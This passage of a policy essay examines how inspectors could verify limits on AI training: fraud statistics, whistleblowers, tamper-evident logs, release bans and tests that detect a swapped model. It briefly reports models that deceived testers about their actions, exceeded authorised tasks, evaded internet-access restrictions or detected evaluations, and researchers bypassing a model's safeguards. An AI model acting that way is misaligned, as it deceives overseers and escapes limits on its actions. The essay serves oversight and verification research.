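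The following month Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq, which could now expect him to talk, blamed him for the concealment and led inspectors to a chicken farm where crates held more than half a million pages. It also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel. By then inspectors had spent more than four years in the country with broad legal powers. They had caught several false declarations by comparing them with outside evidence, but they had not found the archive. They also could not assume that the crates were complete, because Iraq had decided what to leave in them.

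Missing records later hurt Iraq as well. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its forbidden weapons, and it could not document the destruction well enough to convince inspectors afterwards. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles. A developer that deletes its logs and then obeys the limit could have the same trouble proving that it complied.

### How companies discover fraud

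Companies offer far more cases than arms control does. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about people who steal from or cheat their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits exposed 15%, managers' reviews 13% and document examination 5%. External audits exposed 2%, although outside auditors checked the financial statements of 83% of the victims.

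The fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of cases and false electronic ones in 28%. They deleted or withheld electronic files in 17%. Only 11% of the cases involved no attempt at concealment.

The survey's design limits what these numbers can show about inspecting AI developers. Each examiner described the largest case he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and the report includes only finished investigations with an identified culprit, so it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. The respondents were volunteers, and 43% of the cases came from the United States and Canada. The percentages give the share of discovered frauds that each method exposed, but an inspector would want to know what share of all frauds a method such as an audit would expose.

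Ordinary external auditors check whether a company's accounts are broadly right, so they may miss a theft that is small relative to its revenue. Inspectors with access to job logs would be looking for one kind of violation and could expect to do better than 2%. But the survey covers people who cheat their employers, whereas a secret training run might benefit the company, so colleagues might be slower to report it.

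The figures are still a reason not to rely on routine document checks alone, since tips exposed nearly three times as many of these frauds as internal audits did. Documents remain useful after a tip, because inspectors then know which of a million records to open.

### Whistleblowers

Many people on a large training project could tell inspectors about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' technical papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% if only 20 people knew. A government could lower the chance further by picking a small, loyal team and watching it closely, which Baker and colleagues see as the main limit of methods that depend on people.

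The assumption of independence is generous, since colleagues share loyalties and fears. ACFE's data also show little sign that larger groups are caught sooner. The median fraud lasted 12 months before discovery whether it involved one person, two, or three or more. The data exclude groups that were never caught, so they cannot settle whether larger groups are easier to detect.

Employees can report only what they recognise as a violation. Someone who maintains a cluster may not know what the company has told the inspectors about it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting staff read some of their employer's declarations in confidence. They also propose that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence the employees. Scher also proposes secure anonymous channels and asylum for a whistleblower's family.

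He also proposes paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement between states might produce no fines, so its members would need to set up a fund. ACFE's evidence on rewards is mixed. Organisations that offered them discovered frauds after a median of 8 months, compared with 12 for the others, but their median loss was only 7% lower, the smallest difference for any of the 18 precautions in the survey.

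Scher recommends training staff to spot violations, but the measured effect of such training is doubtful. ACFE claims that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who did so had received training. However, 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so trained staff would have supplied about two-thirds of the tips even if the training had made no difference.

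Automation may reduce the number of witnesses. If AI agents do most of the engineering, a forbidden training run might need only a few managers and data-centre technicians. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train these agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the plan and could report it themselves.

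### Private interviews

In an interview, an employee may expose a violation without meaning to. Inspectors can ask several people separately what a job was for, then compare their answers with each other and with the log. People who have agreed on a lie must give matching answers even to questions they did not expect. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff.

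It is harder to decide how private the interview should be. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee it to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. That would reassure a government worried about losing secrets, but few researchers would accuse their government in front of one of its officials. Baker and colleagues would protect secrets by agreeing in advance on a narrow set of questions, so the employee could speak to the inspectors alone.

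Scher also disagrees with Baker and colleagues about lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their staff, though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher would fund research into better methods. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because governments could abuse effective lie detectors.

Estimates of how well people-based methods would work also vary. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues rate both as unclear in effectiveness because the results depend on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. None of these writers reports a trial at an AI developer.

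### Attestations and tamper-evident logs

Scher borrows from American company law in proposing that several employees sign statements of compliance. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify their companies' financial reports every quarter and face criminal penalties for false statements. Under a similar rule for AI developers, each signatory would have to ask what the company was training or risk prosecution by signing without knowing. The rule might also prompt someone reluctant to sign to go to the inspectors.

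Scher expects attestations to fail against a highly competent adversary. A government running a secret project could choose signatories who knew nothing about it, whose statements would be sincere but false. It could also order people to lie and promise never to prosecute them. The threat of punishment deters lying only where the courts are independent of the violator.

Tamper-evident logs would extend the signed code ledger described earlier to other records, such as job logs. Each new entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing or removing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, and the log no longer matches the fingerprints inspectors hold.

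Such a log omits any job started outside the system. But it makes lying harder, because the developer has to invent its story when it makes the entry, before it knows which other records the inspectors will collect. A label entered in March might have to agree with a power reading, a purchase order and an employee's account that inspectors first see in June.

### Inspections at short notice

A developer that knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through challenge inspections, which a member state can request at short notice at any facility in any other member state, and which the inspected state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used the procedure, as Scher notes, so the convention provides a legal model but no evidence of how well the inspections work.

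ACFE's data on surprise audits are more encouraging. Organisations that ran them detected frauds after a median of 8 months, compared with 16 months at organisations that didn't, and their median loss was about half as large. Some of the difference may arise because organisations that run surprise audits are also more careful in other ways.

Inspectors need to reach files faster than machines, because an engineer can stop a job and delete its logs in minutes, while a company could not empty a building of 100,000 chips in a few days. Inspectors who arrive without warning would therefore need to copy the storage systems before asking questions. Tamper-evident logs would help, because inspectors would already hold fingerprints of the logs that would reveal the deletion. As a related precaution, Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the checks and keeping others secret, so that a violator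 cannot prepare for all of them.

Challenge inspections are also one of the few ways for inspectors to reach records that nobody has offered them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that uses them, along with whistleblowers, intelligence and other methods, to locate undeclared chips. Scher's later catalogue also includes international warrants to search buildings, files and computers. A judge accepted by the host country might approve each warrant. But inspectors still need a reason to choose a particular building, and that usually has to come from a tip, intelligence or a physical search for data centres.

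### Which violators would documents catch?

Inspecting documents should work best at companies that intend to comply. These companies keep mostly honest records, so inspectors could use them to find a team that had misread the rule or a training run that had grown past the limit. Scher describes established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek as generally law-abiding. He estimates informally that a credible criminal ban on advanced AI research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If he is right, most violations that inspectors found at such companies would be mistakes, and the records would be good enough to correct them.

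Documents could expose deliberate cheating in a divided company, where some people break the rule and others would object if they knew. The people involved need engineers, machines and money that their colleagues also manage, so they leave traces in records they do not control. A worried employee can tell inspectors where to look, and preserved logs can confirm the employee's account. Exposure is less likely when the order to cheat comes from someone more senior. In ACFE's cases, frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, and frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months. A secret training run that a chief executive protected could finish long before anyone exposed it.

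Document inspection is least likely to catch a covert project run by a state. The state can staff it with a small vetted team, keep its records away from every declared company, and punish anyone who talks. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research. He expects the problem to get worse if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any human experts.

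A hidden site could break a training limit without being enormous. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training limit, while 1,000 chips would need about a month. Inspectors would have to find a site of that size quickly, and they could trace it through a declared company's logs only if its chips or staff had come from that company.

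Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. National intelligence may also help, since Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments' intelligence services rather than through its own work. So if a state is cheating, documents would mainly help inspectors follow up leads from other sources. For example, inspectors could check whether chips that a company says it scrapped have a disposal record, or where the members of a research team went after resigning together.

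## What a ban on new model releases covers and can reveal

Document inspection works only as far as the developer's records are true and complete. Inspectors can check a release ban from outside, because anyone with an account can see which models a company offers. The ban restricts outside access to a fixed list of models, which the parties draw up when the training limit begins. The developer can still use other models internally.

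Governments can restrict models in ways other than banning new releases. A ban on training forbids the computation that creates a model, even if nobody outside the company would ever use it. A licensing system allows new releases if a regulator approves each one beforehand. In a staged release, a developer offers a model to a few users first and widens access later. The US government asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, limiting it to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A recall withdraws a model that people already use.

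The US order that made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 amounted to a recall. Anthropic had launched both models on 9 June 2026, with Mythos 5 as a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later, an export-control directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using them. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities.

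The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had taken steps to address the models' risks, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. The episode showed that a government can have a widely used model switched off within hours, though the controls were unrelated to any limit on training.

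### What a ban adds to verification

Without a ban, inspectors can learn little from a new model's launch about whether its developer broke a training limit. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading lab's major releases was 49 days in 2026. At that pace, a lab would launch three or four models in six months, and inspectors would have to find out when and how it had trained each one. Under a ban, any unlisted model on the market is a breach that a customer, journalist or competitor can report.

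An unlisted model is weaker evidence of forbidden training, because the developer may have finished it before the limit began. Inspectors could look for clues to its age. If a model without web access correctly answers questions about events after the limit began, someone probably trained it after that date, unless the developer put the facts in hidden instructions. Inspectors could then ask for the log of its training job. Scher also suggests comparing product releases with a developer's records. A new product with no matching release approval or training job would show that the records were incomplete.

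With a fixed list, inspectors also know which models should be running on the machines that serve customers. They can collect sample answers from each listed model once and compare later answers with them, whereas frequent new releases would require new samples every few weeks. The commenter who proposed release bans in reply to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also suggested checking that every model in the chips' memory matched a registered one. This hardware-based check would need a fixed list too.

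A ban also lowers *G*, the gain from secret training in the earlier inequality, by keeping the new model off the market.

### What counts as a release

Neither the commenter nor Clymer defined a release, and a loose definition would leave much of the market outside the ban. Publishing weights is the hardest kind of release to undo, because the developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. A workable rule would count publication as release even if the developer charged nothing and ran no service. This would stop academics and small companies from publishing new models, including many too small to matter to a training limit. Exempting models below a set amount of training compute would spare those small models, but inspectors would then have to verify how much compute each one had used.

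Both paid and free access should count as release, since a developer could give away a new model to attract customers for other products. The ban also needs to cover products that use a model without naming it, such as a search engine that answers queries with an unlisted model. Inspectors would then have to examine every product that might contain a model, and companies would have to delay improvements to some products that few people think of as AI.

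A ban that exempted selected partners would let a developer sell to its largest customers. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies before lifting the controls. A workable rule would count access by anyone outside the developer as a release, except for named testers who may only evaluate the model. This would delay some valuable uses. For example, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to its partners to help them defend computer systems against attack. The list should also state who may use each model. Otherwise, a developer could turn a partners-only release into a public one without adding an entry, because both can use the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do.

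A release ban can be unfair to developers whose models are finished but not yet released. If the list of permitted models includes only those already on sale, a company that launched the day before the ban keeps its product, while a competitor that planned to launch a week later cannot sell a model it trained lawfully. Companies expecting a ban would also have a reason to rush their releases. If the list includes unreleased models, developers could register dozens of half-trained ones, and the public could no longer treat every new model as a breach. A workable rule would have developers register the fingerprints of unreleased models on the first day but keep them off the market. Developers would lose sales, but inspectors could later confirm that a registered file dated from before the limit.

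### What counts as a new model

A fine-tune is a model adjusted with further training, for example to draft contracts. It has new weights, but a release ban that counted every fine-tune as a new model would end a common business service. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Under the same guidelines, a developer's later work on its own model counts as part of that model's lifecycle.

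Those thresholds suit a law about who must write documentation, but they are much too loose for a training limit. A third of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example is 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. A release ban would need a far lower cap, and it would have to apply to the total of all changes to a model since the limit began, so that a developer could not retrain the model in many small steps, each under the cap. Even a low cap would rule out some useful fine-tunes, and some that it allowed might still improve a model considerably.

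Developers can silently update a model without changing its name, so the rule should permit specific weights, identified by their fingerprint, rather than product names. Developers would then have to register even routine changes. For example, they often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even though it involves no training. Inspectors could repeat the compression on the registered original and check that the files match, but each check would delay the release of the cheaper version.

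A developer can also keep an old model's weights unchanged and give it new tools, such as a web browser, a longer memory or a program that makes it check its answers. A ban meant to verify a training limit should allow this, because no training takes place. But the product may become much more capable during a supposed pause. Developers should at least log these changes, so that if the product's test scores rise, inspectors can check whether the changes explain it.

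Developers also make small models by training them on a larger model's outputs, a process called distillation. The small model might do nothing that the larger one could not, and it would be cheaper to run, so a ban would deprive customers of lower prices. But a developer could distil a secret new model and claim that the result came from a listed one. A workable rule would treat every distilled model as new, perhaps with an exception for models whose training inspectors had supervised from the start.

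Safety patches are the strongest case for an exception to the ban. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 was a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests and stops the main model from answering them. Users would instead get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A ban on every newly trained model would have prevented this fix. The rule could allow filters that only block requests or pass them to another listed model. Patches that retrain the main model would need a compute cap and tests before and after. Inspectors would have to review patches quickly, and a developer might label an improvement as a patch. Filters also inconvenience users. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often.

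### How existing laws define release

The EU's AI Act covers most of these forms of access. Under the act, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The act's introductory recitals mention online access, direct downloads and physical copies. They exclude models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

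Companies do not need the European Commission's approval to launch a general-purpose model in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act contains no general limit on training, so the EU would probably need new legislation to ban all new releases.

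New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and testing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's disclosure law. Under the amended law, developers must publish and report safety information, but they do not need the state's permission to launch a model.

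China comes closer to a licensing system, at least for public services. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026 that the requirements depend mainly on whether a company provides generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to complete a security assessment and file with regulators before launch, and officials can inspect its training data and algorithms. Zhao said that publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a public service, so regulators might be unable to block the type of release that is hardest to reverse.

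The US government stopped Fable 5 with export controls. Ten days earlier, it had issued an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. According to R&D World, a model's hacking ability, measured by a classified benchmark, triggers the review. In a June statement, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but called for a transparent process set out in law. A release ban tied to a training limit would need a different legal test, because it would block new models even if they were safe.

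### Detecting a replaced model

The weight fingerprints described earlier are conclusive when inspectors can read the weight file, but customers see only the model's output. Inspectors also need to know that the file they examined is the one customers are using. Scher and Thiergart suggest running models inside secure areas of chips that can confirm which code and weights are in use. They warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

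From outside, inspectors can repeat a set of test questions and see whether the scores change. This is easy to understand but fairly insensitive, since two models can get the same questions right and behave differently elsewhere. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical comparison that does not need correct answers. An auditor puts the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test, collecting several answers to each prompt from both. The auditor then measures how often two answers have the same token, a word or piece of a word, in the same position. The distance between the models is

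*S*(trusted, trusted) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(trusted, service),

where *S* is the average number of matching positions. Suppose that two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, while an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the service ran the same model, the expected distance would be zero. To judge whether 6 could be chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers between the two groups and recalculates. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

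Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In a typical case, the test detected a compressed or watermarked model 77% of the time. It detected a fine-tuned model more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested with Wikipedia passages. An inspector would therefore not have to guess what a developer had trained its model to do. The test distinguished nearly all the different models from each other every time, but it detected only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

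In a test of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, 11 served models that differed from the weights Meta had published. Providers may compress a model, watermark it or run it incorrectly, so many differences would have nothing to do with forbidden training. Some alarms would also occur by chance. With a 5% significance threshold, a daily test would wrongly flag an honest service about 18 times a year, so inspectors would need a stricter threshold or a second test before acting.

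*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to monitor models continuously. The researchers sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the most likely next tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning in models of up to 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year for each service, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return the necessary probabilities. The method also cannot distinguish retraining from a change to the model's hidden instructions or a move to different chips.

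Hidden instructions are a particular problem for text-based tests. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five models the kind of extra instructions that providers commonly add, without changing the weights. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported that the model had been replaced in 67% of cases. Wang and colleagues' own test instead offered each model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and recorded which one it picked. This test raised false alarms in 7% of cases and, in a separate trial, distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. That makes it better suited to a rule that lets developers add new tools and instructions to an old model.

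Researchers designed these tests mainly for customers who suspect a provider of substituting a cheaper model, and none of the experiments involved a developer trying to deceive a government. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-only method reliably catches a determined provider, which can recognise well-known test questions or send only some requests to the substitute. The test in *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tried on commercial services, and it also caught mixed traffic when the substitute handled enough requests to save the provider a meaningful amount of money. A developer that diverted a very small share of requests might still avoid detection.

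Inspectors would also need a trustworthy reference for comparison. Someone checking a reseller can compare its answers with those from the original developer's service, but that does not help when the developer is the suspect. Inspectors would have to save answers from each listed model when the ban began, or keep a copy of its weights in a secure place. With a copy, they could repeat individual requests using the same random numbers the service used to choose its words, which the developer would have to disclose. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this leaves far less room for cheating than comparing averages, because the answer should then be almost completely predictable. Inspectors should also send some requests through ordinary customer accounts, because otherwise the developer could give them the old model while giving other customers the new one.

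### Unexplained gains in capability

If an agreement limits both compute and research, a developer's models should stop improving. Scher proposes that outsiders test models regularly and look for gains that the permitted work cannot explain. He places this eleventh of his 12 mechanisms for declared organisations. He thinks it would be most useful where inspectors can see little of how a company develops its models.

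A higher score could have several innocent causes. The developer may have added tools, let the model work longer on each task, or made a permitted fine-tune. The test questions may have leaked onto the internet and from there into the fine-tuning data. If a model solves 60% of 500 tasks and inspectors later test it on 500 new ones of equal difficulty, its score could also move by about six percentage points by chance alone. Scher adds that researchers cannot reliably predict how much a given amount of compute or research should improve a model, so inspectors would have no exact expected score to compare with the result.

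A gain is therefore a reason to investigate, and identity tests help narrow the possible causes. If the weights still match the registered fingerprint, inspectors can check the tools and the time allowed for each task. If the weights have changed, they can ask which job produced the new file and whether its compute fits under the cap. They could also rerun the old model with the new tools to see whether its score rises by the same amount. If it does, the tools explain the gain. If it doesn't, and the developer can't show a permitted training job that would explain the gain, the suspicion of unpermitted training becomes much stronger.

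A flat score is also weak evidence of compliance, since the model may have detected the test, a problem described earlier. A developer could submit an old model while keeping a better one secret. Inspectors might get access to new models before release, but they cannot evaluate a model the developer has hidden.

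## Whether a release ban stops training

Outsiders can see whether a company has launched a new model, but they cannot see whether it is training one. A release ban therefore limits training only if developers stop training models that they cannot sell. The argument that they would stop has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers pay for frontier training (the training of the most advanced models) because they expect to sell the result.
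2. A release ban removes that income.
3. Nothing else a developer could do with a new model would justify the cost.
4. Developers therefore stop training until the ban ends.

### Income from sales

The first premise fits how the largest developers finance themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company does not expect a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In early September 2026, investors still valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. Valuations this high are hard to explain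 unless investors expect very large sales later.

Investors who will wait until 2030 for a profit might also wait out a six-month ban. A temporary ban delays the income from a new model, and the cost of the delay depends on how long the developer expects it to last. Training during the ban is worthwhile if

*V* / (1 + *r*)ᵀ + *I* > *C*,

where *V* is what sales would be worth without a delay, *r* is the yearly return investors require, *T* is the expected delay in years, *I* is what the model is worth to its developer unreleased, and *C* is the cost of training it.

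Suppose a run costs $1 billion, sales would be worth $3 billion, investors require a 20% annual return, and the model is worth nothing until it is released. A six-month delay lowers the value of the sales to about $2.7 billion, so the developer still trains. The ban would have to last about six years before the delay alone made the run unprofitable. But models also go out of date. If better methods also halved the model's sales value with each year of delay, a ban of about 15 months would make the run unprofitable.

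A fixed end date weakens a ban. A developer whose training run takes 90 days could start it 90 days before the ban ends and have the model ready to sell when it does. A six-month ban would then delay the run by only about three months, which the developer could spend improving its methods. If the ban had no end date, the developer would have to guess when it would end, and a cautious one might not risk paying for the run.

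The cost of training may also be lower than it looks, because the developer has already bought or rented the chips. In the earlier power-bill example, 100,000 chips used about 100 gigawatt-hours in 30 days, which would cost $7 million at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. The larger cost is the income the developer gives up by not using the chips to serve customers, and this would shrink if demand for its old models stopped growing. A release ban might therefore affect a developer's decision to build its next data centre more than its use of the ones it has.

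Investors could either discourage or encourage training during a release ban. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders might refuse to fund training that brings in no revenue, or they might press managers to have a strong model ready when the ban ends. OpenAI's August pause revealed little about how investors would react, since Altman said that it would affect later releases and that the company still expected to ship new models soon. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the length of the slowdown would depend partly on market pressure. A long ban would probably hurt a company that relies on investors sooner than it would hurt Google, which can pay for training from its advertising profits.

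### Internal deployment

The third premise is the weakest. A developer can use a model in its own work without releasing it to customers, which is called internal deployment. The model might write the code for an experiment, run it and analyse the results. If the experiments lead to better training methods, the developer could use them to train a better model, then use that model for the next round of research.

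Developers already do some of this. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was the first model for which other models had played a significant role in supervising training. LifeArchitect.ai's tracking page *GPT 6* quotes an account from 26 August, eight days before Astra's launch. According to that account, the model could take an idea for an experiment inside the company, build the experiment in OpenAI's code base, run it and return the results.

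This kind of use raises *I* in the inequality above. If a developer spent $5 billion a year on research and an internal model made that research 20% more productive, the model would be worth about $1 billion in its first year. That would pay for the whole run in the example, so the developer would train the model no matter how long the ban lasted.

It is uncertain how much internal models speed up research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models for the ratings, and the figures do not measure how much faster the work went. The think tank IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considers the resulting acceleration less well understood.

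Unreleased models have also produced publishable science. On 1 August, OpenAI credited new mathematical results to an internal version of Astra, a month before customers could use it. On 6 October, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model and warned that results without formal, machine-checkable proofs could contain errors. Such publications can attract staff and investors while the model earns nothing from customers.

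After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the base model, the product of the first large stage of training, for further training, according to press reports. OpenAI had planned to release Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it had gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. The company planned to concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report.

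NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* notes that OpenAI had also paused training of some of its most capable models by then. It did so to strengthen its safeguards after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, so the pause is not evidence that cancelling a release stops training. The cancellation is only a weak test of a release ban, because OpenAI chose to cancel, could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and had reason to expect that it could sell the next model.

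A government has even less need to sell its models. It might pay for a model that finds weaknesses in a rival's computer systems or repairs its own, and the model would be more useful to it if nobody else had access. A release ban could make training unprofitable for every commercial developer and still not stop a government from training a model like this.

The objection is weaker if everyone expects the ban to be permanent. Faster research is valuable to a company mainly because it leads to models the company can sell later, so a permanent ban would lower *I* as well as *V*. But the developer could still use a private model to write software or design drugs, and sell those products without giving anyone outside the company access to the model. A rule that defines release as outside access would not cover such sales.

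### Stockpiling

If training continues during a ban, developers accumulate unreleased models and can release all of that progress at once when the ban ends. At the 49-day pace of major releases mentioned earlier, a one-year ban would hold back about seven launches from a single lab. Customers, schools and security teams would normally have had weeks to adjust to each of those models, but after the ban they might receive only the last and strongest one.

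Even if a ban did stop training, developers could still stockpile smaller advances. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, considers a rule that developers use all their compute to serve outside customers. Developers could not train frontier models under this rule, but the group warns that they might generate training data for later use. Their staff would also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. When the rule ended, the first new training run would benefit from the data and the efficiency gains.

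Chips can accumulate too. AI Futures Project points out that a long international agreement could leave the world with a lot of compute that nobody is using to advance AI. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could use all of it for training, and progress might be extremely fast. The group's earlier plan for an international agreement included "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this. It thinks such a measure matters less for domestic rules, which would probably last a year or so at most.

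The parties could reduce the shock of ending a release ban by lifting it in stages. They might let each developer release its oldest held-back model first and require an interval before the next. This would give outsiders time to test each model. But developers would wait longer for revenue, and the strongest models would remain inside the companies in the meantime.

### What outsiders lose

As long as the strongest models stay private, the public cannot judge how capable AI has become. Scientists and the people who defend hospitals and banks against hackers cannot use those models. Outside researchers also cannot look for faults that the developer missed, such as those Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5.

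Developers often publish their safety evidence when they launch a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the model's launch and includes sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. On the same day, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported an internal test of whether models go beyond their authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. Companies can publish such results without a launch, as OpenAI did when it described GPT-6.1 Astra's failures. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, and outsiders had no copy of the model with which to check its account.

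Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models released to users. A developer that did not expect to release a model might test it less thoroughly, even though the model could still do harm. The Bulgarian newspaper *Standart* reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, played a main part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

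### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Arms control has a precedent for restricting the visible stages of a technology without restricting laboratory research. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's long-range missiles. Article V forbade them to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

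The word "develop" could have covered research. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that year that the ban on development began only when a prototype or an early working model entered field testing. He said both sides understood the word this way, and an important reason was that laboratory work was hard to verify by "national technical means". These were satellites and other sensors that each country operated from outside the other's territory.

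A release ban has a similar advantage, because outsiders can observe the activity it forbids. American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty. An unlisted AI model on sale would be easier to detect, because customers could notice it.

The treaty also shows how permitted work can shorten the time between the end of a limit and deployment. While the treaty was in force, the United States continued research on missile defence and some tests of fixed, land-based systems, which the treaty allowed. It withdrew in June 2002 and placed its first new interceptor in a silo in Alaska in July 2004.

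AI models are more useful than missile defences before they are deployed. An interceptor could not protect anyone while it was in a laboratory, and engineers could not rely on it until they had fired it at a target. The negotiators therefore removed much of the military benefit of the research by forbidding field tests. An AI developer can test a model fully on its own machines and then use it there. The nearest equivalent to a field test would be the model's first real work inside the company, which outsiders cannot see.

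A release ban would also give less warning than limits on missile defence did. Large radars took years to build, so each country could expect to notice if the other was preparing a nationwide defence. A company could offer a finished model to millions of customers within hours of a ban ending or collapsing. Unlike an interceptor, an AI model can also help to build its successor.

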